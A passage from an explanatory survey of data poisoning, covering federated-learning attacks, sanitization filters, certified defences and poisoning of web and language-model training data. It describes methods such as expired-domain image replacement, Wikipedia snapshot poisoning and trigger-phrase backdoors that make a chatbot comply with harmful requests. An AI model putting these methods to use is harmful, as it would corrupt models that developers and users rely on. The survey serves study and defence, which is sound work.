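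The theorem requires a convex loss, which has no separate local minima, and enough data to determine each user's model. Deep networks generally do not meet these conditions, although the argument can apply to training only their last layer. The theorem also sets no limit on how much data the attacker uses. For linear regression, the number of ordinary-looking examples the attacker needs grows with the square of the number of users, so ten times as many users require 100 times as many examples. A cap on each participant's data would block this attack in a large system. The test had one attacker among eleven users, or 9%, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a 0.1% share.

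Farhadkhani and colleagues also doubt that attackers can control only so few participants, since Facebook alone removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. *MPAF* (2022) likewise assumes that attackers add fake participants instead of taking over real ones. With 10% fake participants, its manipulated updates cut accuracy on the Purchase dataset by 32% despite a robust form of averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service keeps out fake accounts, and argue that a provider who cannot do so should fix that before using federated learning. How many participants an attacker can control therefore depends on how well the service verifies them.

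### Robust averaging

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a set length. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and the median keeps only the middle value. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. In the simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most tests with 1% malicious participants. Norm bounding did about as well as the other two and needs little more computation than a plain average.

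Robust aggregation rules work less well when honest participants have very different data, because an honest update can look as unusual as a malicious one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested ten participants, one of whom flipped labels. When all had similar data, a simple linear classifier did noticeably worse with the plain average than with robust rules. When each participant held images of only one class, accuracy fell with every method, but it fell least with the plain average. This is because false labels can distort an update by only a limited amount, while a robust rule may discard the update from the only participant with images of a class.

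More recent results show how badly robust aggregation rules can fail to protect one class. In *GShield*, Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) gave 50 participants differently distributed data and had up to 25% of them relabel one class. On network traffic records, recall for that class fell to 0.2% or less under Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and a filter called FLAME, while the overall F1 score stayed at about 0.7. Their own filter kept recall at 77%. The gap was much smaller on pictures of clothing, where recall was 81% to 89% with the older methods and 92% with theirs.

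During an opening phase, the new filter learns how similar honest updates are, then rejects later updates that differ too much from that pattern. In these tests, the attackers did not take part in the first five to fifteen rounds. A real attacker could join from the start and influence what the filter treats as normal. In the traffic results, all five methods oddly had lower recall with 5% malicious participants than with 10%, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

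Attackers have meanwhile tried to make poisoned data less conspicuous. In *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains an image generator to produce pictures of the source class already labelled as the target class. The attacker limits how long the generator trains so that the resulting updates stay close to honest ones. The attack's success rate was on average about 84% higher than that of earlier methods, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. A server with clean test data could detect a loss near the top of that range.

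## Filtering out poison: tests on spam and film-review data

Unlike a server in federated learning, a developer who holds the training data can examine the examples that mislead the model. The usual defence is sanitization, which removes or corrects suspect examples before training. It works well against crude mislabelling but can fail against an attacker who plans for it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added malicious emails equal to 3% of a benign set. Whichever of five common filters was in place, a spam classifier's error rose from 2.9% to at least 23.7%.

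### What the filters discard

Most filters score each example by how unusual it looks and discard those with the highest scores. The simplest score is the distance from the class centre, which is the average of all inputs with that label. A mislabelled example tends to lie farther from the centre of its stated class than genuine members do. A variant, the slab filter, measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, where a false label is easiest to detect.

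In the averaging classifier example from the start of this subject, adding ten false examples at +30 to the 100 genuine ones in the first class cut accuracy from 84% to 33%. If the defender discards the 5% of each class that lie farthest from the centre, this removes only five of the ten false examples, and accuracy recovers to 78%. Discarding 10% removes all ten and restores accuracy to about 84%, but also removes 11 genuine examples. Ten false examples at +1 would survive the 5% filter, because about seven genuine examples lie farther out, but they would lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

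A second kind of filter trains a model on all the data and discards the examples with the highest loss. If most labels are correct, the mislabelled examples have a high loss. Correctly labelled but unusual examples, such as a newsletter the user wanted, also have a high loss, so the filter discards them too. The method fails once a neural network has memorised the false labels, because the loss on those examples is then as low as on the rest.

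Other filters compare examples with one another. Koh and colleagues tested two of these. One drops examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. The other finds the few directions in which the data vary most and drops examples that those directions describe badly.

Even a filter that catches all the poison discards some good data. Koh and colleagues used the Enron spam collection, with 4,137 training emails, so 3% poison was about 124 emails. Their filters discarded 5% of each class, about 213 emails in total, of which at least 89 were genuine. Without an attack, all the discarded emails would be genuine, and a defender does not know in advance whether the data has been poisoned.

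### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

A defender can also correct a suspect label and keep the example. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) compares each training example with the k training examples most similar to it. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold, the example takes that label.

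The method works well on flipped labels far from the boundary, because nearly all the neighbours there still have the correct label. These flips do the most harm to a linear classifier. Near the boundary the two classes mix, so the method also changes some correct labels. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally, and so to move the boundary only slightly.

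They tested the relabelling defence on linear classifiers for breast cancer records, the digits 1 and 7, and spam, each trained on 100 examples. The attacker knew the training data and the learning method. To choose each flip, the attacker tried flipping every remaining label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, and kept the flip that raised the validation loss most. On the cancer data, flipping 20% of labels raised the average error to 2.8 times its level without poisoning. The figure was 6.0 times on the digits and 4.5 times on spam. Relabelling brought the error close to its original level on the cancer and spam data, and left it only slightly higher on the digits.

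Without an attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly less accurate. The best k depends on how many labels were flipped. A large k worked better when there were many flips and a small k when there were few or none, and the defender needs a small set of trusted examples to choose between them. Relabelling needs much less computation than the SpamBayes defence that retrained a filter for every message. However, the attacker in these tests did not take the relabelling into account. Paudice and colleagues left for later work attackers who try to avoid detection or who place malicious points so that they support one another.

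### The most damage that can pass a filter

Trying one attack after another cannot show that a filter is safe, since a better attack may exist. In their 2017 paper, Steinhardt and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the damage from any malicious examples that pass a given filter. Let ε be the number of malicious examples per benign one, and let θ be any set of model parameters. Then

loss on benign data after poisoning ≤ L(D, θ) + ε · (the highest loss at θ of any example that passes the filter),

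where L(D, θ) is the average loss on the benign set.

The trained model's total loss on the poisoned set cannot exceed the total at θ, as in the limit that Suya and colleagues later proved. Here the filter determines how much each malicious example can add to the total at θ.

Every θ gives a valid limit, so the defender can look for the lowest one. If ε is 3%, accurate parameters with large weights might have a benign loss of 0.05 but a worst-example loss of 10, which gives a limit of 0.05 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.35. Smaller weights might have a benign loss of 0.10 and a worst-example loss of 3, which gives 0.10 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.19. With the hinge loss, the error rate also cannot exceed 19%.

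The search repeatedly finds the example that passes the filter and has the highest loss under the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce both the benign loss and the loss on that example. The examples it finds also form an attack. If training on them produces a total loss close to the limit, the defender knows that the limit can't be much lower and that no attack that passes the filter can push the total loss much higher.

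The guarantee depends on two approximations: that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the benign training data, and that the filter doesn't remove enough genuine examples to change the model. The loss must also be convex, which excludes deep networks. Since the calculation requires the benign data on its own, it can be used to test a defence at the design stage but not to certify a system that already holds poisoned data.

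Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender has. They trained support vector machines (SVMs) and combined the distance and slab filters. On the digits 1 and 7 and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with malicious examples equal to 30% of the benign set. The calculated limits were 7% and 10%.

The same ideal filter failed on IMDB, a collection of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Adding malicious reviews equal to 3% of the benign set raised the error from 12% to 23%. The classifier counts the words in each review, and there are 89,527 different words but only 25,000 training reviews. Most words are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film, but they increase the distances between reviews. The filter must therefore allow large distances, even though the two class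 centres are close together. The gap between the attack and the limit was also wide on text, so a stronger attack might exist.

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that include the poison. This made little difference on the digits with up to 5% poison, but with 30% the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The malicious examples moved the centres and so turned the line between them. The slab filter then measured distance in the wrong direction and could accept points that the original filter would have rejected.

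### Attacks adapted to the filter

Koh and colleagues turned to amounts of poison that an attacker might plausibly control, 3% or less, and to filters a defender could actually run. Their attacker had to defeat all five filters with one set of malicious examples, without knowing which the defender would use. They ran three attacks against linear SVMs:

- The influence attack moves malicious points in the direction that raises the test loss, as in the earlier SVM attack, and after each step pulls them back within the filter's limits.
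- The KKT attack first chooses "decoy" parameters that do badly on test data but fit the benign training data well. It then solves for malicious points that make training settle there, using the same balance of gradients that Gradient Canceling later applied to neural networks.
- The min-max attack repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current model, as Steinhardt and colleagues did, but only from points that have a low loss under the decoy parameters.

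The table shows the error on clean test data after 3% poisoning. Each figure is for whichever of the five filters protected the classifier best.

| Attack | Enron spam | IMDB reviews | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | n/a |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

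Poisoning did less damage on image data. The influence attack raised the error on images of dogs and fish from about 1% to 8% and hardly changed it on images of the digits 1 and 7. These results agree with the earlier limits.

The filters worked well against older attacks. The 2017 version of the min-max attack, which lacks the decoy parameters, reached only 10.0% on Enron because the loss filter caught much of its poison. Koh and colleagues also tested an attack that copies test examples, reverses their labels and adds them to the training set. It did far less damage than the new attacks. They concluded that an attacker probably has to control the content of the examples, as well as the labels, to do great harm when a filter is in place.

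These results are for an attacker who knows the benign training set, the test set and the victim's training method. When the defender departed from that method, by using a different loss or making a single pass over the data, all three attacks still beat four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. A person might also have spotted the malicious emails, because they were lists of word counts that need not correspond to any readable sentence.

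In these tests, stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large weights) generally made the attacks more harmful when the distance filter was in use, even though it limits the effect of any single example. A more restricted model cannot fit both the poison and the benign data, so it loses accuracy on the benign data.

### Why clustered poison looks normal

A filter that looks for unusual examples compares each one with the rest of the training set, including the other malicious examples. If several malicious examples lie close together, each has near neighbours and passes the nearest-neighbour filter, even when the whole group is far from any genuine data. A cluster can also affect the filter based on directions of variation, by adding enough variation along its own direction that the filter keeps that direction. The loss filter is vulnerable because fitting one odd example reduces a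 model's total loss only slightly, while fitting fifty similar ones reduces it a lot, and the examples have low loss once the model fits them.

Clustering the malicious points does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, any model an attacker can produce with many different malicious points can also be produced with copies of just two, one for each label. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that any point between two acceptable points is also acceptable. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can avoid this by adding a little random variation to the copies.

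The filters based on class centres resist clustering, because 3% of the data can hardly move an average when the other points are tightly grouped. The attacker instead treats the distance these filters permit as a limit and looks for the most harmful points within it. The distance filter is still essential, since without it a single point could change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few more percentage points, as did the loss filter on Enron. The attacks would have been just as effective without the other two filters.

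### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A different approach leaves the poison in the training set and limits its effect. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced the defence that Lu and colleagues tried against Gradient Canceling, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each prediction. An inserted example lands in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

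Suppose 180 models vote for "dog" and 50 for "cat", the runner-up. A corrupted model can take a vote from "dog" and give it to "cat", which narrows the lead of 130 by two. After 64 insertions the worst possible result is 116 to 114, and "dog" still wins. With 65 the vote could be tied. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up b, the answer is safe against

(a − b) / 2

insertions, rounded down, with one vote taken off the lead first if a tie would go to the runner-up.

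The guarantee holds for any malicious examples, however the attacker computed them, and it also covers deletions. A label flip counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting one example and inserting another, which may fall in a different part. The 180-to-50 vote is therefore safe against 32 flips.

The part an example goes into must not depend on the rest of the dataset, or inserting one example could change many parts. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values to choose the part. They also sort each part and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.

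The measure was the attack size at which half the test images are still classified correctly, with a guarantee that the attack cannot change the classification. The traffic signs come from a German collection with 43 classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Insertions that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
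| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting CIFAR-10's photographs into 50 parts lowers accuracy by about 25 points, from the roughly 95% that an ordinary network reaches when trained on all of them. In return, it protects against nine poisoned images, or 0.018% of the benign set. Each model trains on only about 1,000 photographs and is right 56% of the time by itself. Using more parts means an attacker has more votes to overturn, but it also makes the models weaker and less likely to agree, and on photographs the second effect is larger. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was 44.5%, so no attack size met the 50% mark.

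The guarantee applies to each test image separately, even if the attacker chooses different insertions for each one. An indiscriminate attacker has to use the same insertions against every image, so accuracy after nine insertions into CIFAR-10 cannot fall below 50% and would probably stay well above it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

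Later variants let the parts overlap or draw them at random, but a much better method of this kind may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poison that any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is correct, splitting and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the most data-efficient learner available is trained on each part. Improving the guarantee would then mean finding learners that need fewer examples, so that the data could be split into more parts.

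### Guarantees against false labels

If an attacker can change only labels, the defender can trust the inputs, which makes much stronger guarantees possible. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea of flipping every training label at random with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this many times. The final answer is the one most of the classifiers give. If an attacker has changed a few labels beforehand, the random flips largely hide the difference.

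Let p be the share of classifiers that agree with the majority. In the two-class case, the answer cannot change as long as the number of flipped labels is at most

log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q / (1 − q))).

With q = 10% and p = 99.99%, this guarantees protection against only two flips. With q = 40% and the same p, it guarantees protection against 48, but few classifiers trained on such noisy labels would agree so closely. A guarantee against hundreds of flips at a low noise rate needs a p so close to 1 that no practical number of training runs could confirm it.

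Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the repeated training by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a bound on p directly. The kernel correction for SVMs also averages over imagined random flips, but it gives no guarantee.

On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 23 or fewer chosen label flips could change an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier was correct on 81.3% of test images, with a guarantee that the same number of flips could not change its answer. Without an attack, it was 94.5% accurate on the digits 1 and 7, compared with 99.1% for the undefended model. On the IMDB reviews, it was about 79% accurate, while the SVM that Steinhardt and colleagues poisoned was 88% accurate before the attack. The two systems represented the text differently,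 so smoothing is not responsible for the whole gap.

Levine and Feizi obtained larger guarantees by adapting their vote. They learn features from all the images without using any labels, then give each model the labels for its own part. They assign images to parts without regard to their labels, so that one flip affects one vote. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 parts, half the test images withstood 392 flips, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues. Accuracy without an attack was 89.0%, 19 points higher than the best result for insertions. On the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version kept its 95.5% accuracy against as many as 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Presumably the two digits form such distinct groups that the models mainly need the labels to tell which group is which. These guarantees don't hold if the attacker can also insert images, because those images could distort the features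 that all the models share.

### Recent work on targeted poison

Two papers, from 2025 and 2026, study attacks on chosen inputs, so their results do not show how well a defence preserves overall accuracy under indiscriminate poisoning. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how few training labels an attacker must flip to change a linear classifier's prediction for one input. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that the classifier labels as a 4 after two training labels are flipped.

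They proved that finding the smallest number of label flips is NP-complete, so their program computes a lower and an upper limit instead. For the lower limit, it splits the training set into small parts, solves each exactly and adds up the results. Any set of flips that works for the whole training set must also work within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum. The definition favours the attacker because it requires only that some linear classifier fits the altered labels and gives the answer the attacker wants, even though the victim's training might well choose a different classifier.

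*SAGE*, from October 2026, describes a filter for poisoned examples with correct labels, which checking labels cannot detect. An expert first inspects a few training examples. In the main tests, these were two clean images from each of ten classes and two confirmed malicious ones. The filter then compares every other image with these 22 and discards it if its weighted resemblance to the malicious ones is at least one half. Even a small verified set takes careful work, because professional inspectors missed over 86% of malicious images of this kind in earlier research that the paper cites.

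The tests on CIFAR-10 used 500 malicious images among 50,000, meant to make the model misclassify a single photograph. The filter found at least 480 of them on average and discarded 769 to 995 images in all, so between 35% and 51% of what it removed was genuine. With the filter, one attack that had succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials never succeeded. The filter also cut the success rate of four backdoor attacks from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. Another filter, FLARE, cut it to about 10% or less but discarded so much data that accuracy dropped to between 46% and 55%.

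The drop in clean accuracy is harder to interpret. When the researchers trained networks from scratch on the filtered data, accuracy was about 90%, five points lower than without a filter. But accuracy fell by roughly four to seven points in that test with every filter they compared, including one that removed only about 200 images and one that removed about 20,000. So the amount of discarded data cannot explain most of the loss.

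## Poisoned web text and large pretrained models

The filters tested on spam and film reviews need a training set that someone can examine. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from billions of words of unchecked web text, and anyone who publishes a web page may be adding to it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes with only 250 malicious documents. The models still wrote coherent text when the trigger phrase was absent. There is much less evidence that an outsider could make a large language model worse in general.

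### False labels in text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the text supplies both the inputs and the labels. The input is the passage so far, and the label is the token that comes next. Training minimises the average cross-entropy over a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

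where p is the probability that the model gave to the token x_t that actually came next.

Suppose a language model gives "Canberra" a 90% probability and "Sydney" 2% as the next word after "The capital of Australia is". The loss on that word is about 0.1 if the training page has "Canberra" and about 3.9 if it has "Sydney". Training on the page with "Sydney" shifts the model towards the false answer, just as training on a dog labelled as a parrot shifts a classifier towards the wrong label.

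The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows the passage in the training data. If 95 of 100 pages name Canberra as Australia's capital, the model with the lowest loss gives Canberra a probability of 95%, and Canberra remains the most likely answer until the false pages outnumber the true ones. The effect of the poison therefore depends on its share of the pages on that subject, which can be large even when the poison is a tiny part of the whole dataset. An attacker would need an enormous number of pages to change the model's answer about a well-known fact, but perhaps only a few for an obscure one. This account is simplified, because a model combines differently worded passages and may learn that some kinds of page are unreliable.

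In faulty code, the false labels are the tokens that contain the mistake. A loop that stops one item too early may differ from a correct loop by a single character, so nearly all of the program is still correct training data.

After pretraining, developers use two more kinds of data to train a model to answer questions helpfully rather than just continue text. Instruction data pair questions with example answers, so a wrong answer is a false label. Preference data record which of two answers someone judged better, so reversing a judgement flips a label in a two-class problem.

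### How much web data an outsider could control

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this is realistic for web data. They studied ten image collections that, like LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain can replace its images. Each list gives a fixed caption or person's name for every image, so the attacker mislabels an example by changing the picture.

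The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in a collection from 2022 to 6.5% in one from 2010. An outsider could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten collections for less than $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. People still download these lists, and the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

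To see what such control could achieve, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of trials, the model misclassified the one image they had chosen. Targeted poisoning of this kind need not change overall accuracy.

For text, the researchers studied Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Developers use periodic snapshots, and a snapshot keeps any false statement that was on the page when it was taken, even if an editor removes the statement minutes later. Based on past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles if nothing else prevented it, but they expect limits on editing and bans to keep the real figure well below that. The estimate was higher for most of the other languages they examined, with a median of 8.2%. According to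 Souly and colleagues, poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.27% of DOLMA, a typical dataset for training language models.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the image attack. In the collection they could check most thoroughly, the only domain that fitted the pattern of an attack belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

Cryptographic fingerprints of the images would reveal any replacement, and six of the ten collections now publish them. But checking fingerprints also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online five years later, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals exactly. A developer who required an exact match would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. For Wikipedia,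 the researchers suggest holding back each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that this would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% if the snapshot were held for only five minutes.

### Poison Fountain

Some opponents of AI want to poison web data. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (January 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to pass bad training data to the programs that collect text for AI companies. The data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, its creators describe machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

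Landymore, of the news site Futurism, credits the story to the technology publication *The Register*. An anonymous source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that also aimed to make future models less useful.

Landymore reports no measured loss of quality in any model. He is also unsure how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily remove the faulty code from what they collect. To measure the effect, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the faulty code and one without, and compare them on programming tests.

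The project may have little effect, because unrelated bugs may largely cancel out, as random label flips did. But the label-flip results came from small image classifiers, and the same mistake repeated in thousands of programs would not cancel out.

### False answers from live search

A chatbot can repeat a falsehood from the web without having trained on it. Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when a user asks a question, add text from those pages to the model's input, and have the model summarise it. If the pages contain false claims, the summary may repeat them, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

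This probably explains a widely reported case in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blamed the system's poor handling of its sources and a coordinated campaign on Reddit, where members of a forum had been posting the story. The forum had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews calls it r/poison, but Dellinger and a Reddit spokesperson call it r/poisonai. Reddit has taken no action against the forum because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

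DuckDuckGo's model probably did not learn the story in training, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it. One of the posts gave June 7 as the date of death, and Dellinger reported the false answer on June 25. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, so one of those companies would have had to train a new model on the posts and release it within 18 days.

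Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That speed again suggests the chatbots found the ranking through live search, though Schneier presents it as poisoned training data.

If someone tested the model behind DuckDuckGo's answers without web search, the rabies posts would not change its score. Correcting or blocking the false pages solves the problem, whereas a falsehood learned in training can remain until the developer trains the model again. The posts might still end up in a future training set, but the DuckDuckGo case is not evidence that they have made any model less accurate.

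### What 250 documents can do

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the standard setting, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training, so the largest used 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents at random points in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

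They measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 200 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 200 equally likely tokens. Text was noticeably garbled when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

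The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Some earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, a 0.1% share would have been about 155,000 documents of this length.

The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their share of the training data because the trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text. Adding clean text does not show the model what should follow the phrase, so it does not counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

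This reasoning does not extend to general accuracy. True statements about Australia's capital counteract a false one, and clean text adds more of them. The 250 documents had a weight of less than two millionths in the average loss that the largest model was trained to minimise.

The researchers checked ordinary performance with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on five batches of entirely poisoned text near the end of its pretraining, then continued with clean text. The table compares its accuracy on standard tests with that of the clean model.

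| Test | Clean model | Model with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy science questions | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| ARC, hard science questions | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 49.6% | 49.7% |
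| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 68.8% | 69.1% |

The largest change was one percentage point, on a test where the clean model already did badly, and half of the scores rose slightly. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to planting a response, and the experiments give no estimate of how many documents would make a model less accurate in general.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted switch to German, and in additional tests, backdoors from pretraining did not last through the later stages of training. The researchers caution that backdoors might last longer in larger models with more elaborate training.

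### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) studied false statements, which are closer to ordinary mislabelling. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

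Standard benchmarks may include few or no questions about the poisoned subjects, so they can miss this kind of damage, just as overall accuracy missed the mislabelled trucks. A developer would need separate tests for each subject where errors are dangerous.

The poison's share of the whole dataset can also differ greatly from its share of the text on one subject. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that words related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. The dataset would therefore contain little correct text to counter a false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine.

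The 4.8% figure comes from adversarial prompts that the researchers designed, so it is not a loss of accuracy in the usual sense and does not show how often an ordinary patient would get dangerous advice from a poisoned model.

As a defence, the researchers compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. The check found 91.9% of the harmful answers, but nearly one in five of the answers it flagged were harmless. Unlike the filters that discard training examples, it catches errors in the poisoned model's answers without changing the model.

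### Wrong answers and reversed preferences

Instruction datasets are much smaller than web datasets, and developers often buy them from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues also poisoned instruction data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, on a mixture of harmless questions with good answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger phrase and compliant answers. The compliant answers are false labels from the developer's point of view.

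The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data. Training a model to give wrong answers only when a trigger appears can therefore leave its general accuracy almost unchanged.

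Most of the other attacks on instruction and preference data that Souly and colleagues review also plant backdoors. In a 2023 attack, about 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to give chosen words and phrases negative associations. Because such attacks are designed to preserve ordinary behaviour, they are a poor basis for estimating how much accuracy a model would lose from training on wrong answers without a trigger.

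The theory of label noise gives at least some idea of what to expect from reversed preferences. Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which scores each answer. The usual loss is the logistic regression loss, applied to the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score.

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and someone reverses each recorded judgement with a probability of 20%. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for A and B shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would at any reversal rate below one half. With enough data, random reversals should therefore make the reward model less confident without changing which answers it ranks higher.

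An attacker could do more damage by choosing which comparisons to reverse. If 5% of the comparisons concern medicine and the attacker reverses 60% of those, only 3% of all labels are false, but the worse answer is labelled as better in most medical comparisons.

### Flipped labels in tables supplied at use

Some pretrained models learn a new task from labelled examples in their input. Tabular foundation models do this with tables of data, such as records of network traffic. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters. An attacker who can edit the context can therefore poison the model after training.

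*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on telling hostile network traffic from harmless. Each run used a context of 2,000 rows, half from each class, and 1,000 clean test rows. The researchers relabelled some of the hostile rows as harmless and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows accuracy on CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of traffic records. The figures with no relabelled rows come from a separate test in the same study, with contexts of the same size.

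| Labels flipped | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |

With up to 10% of the labels flipped, neither model lost a full percentage point. At 20%, TabICL lost more than 11 points and TabPFN-2.5 about one. The pattern was the same on N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from internet-connected devices, where flipping 20% of the labels left TabICL at 86.9% and TabPFN-2.5 at 99.6%. TabICL's results had a standard deviation of six to seven points between runs, so five runs give only a rough estimate of its average loss.

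The flips all went in one direction, so 20% is more severe than it sounds. If the percentage refers to the whole context, as it does in the study's backdoor test, the researchers relabelled 400 of the 1,000 hostile rows, or 40% of the class. That is not far below the one-half limit for flips that all point to the same wrong class. Both tasks are also very easy, since the models made almost no errors on clean data. Accuracy on a harder task might fall at lower flip rates.

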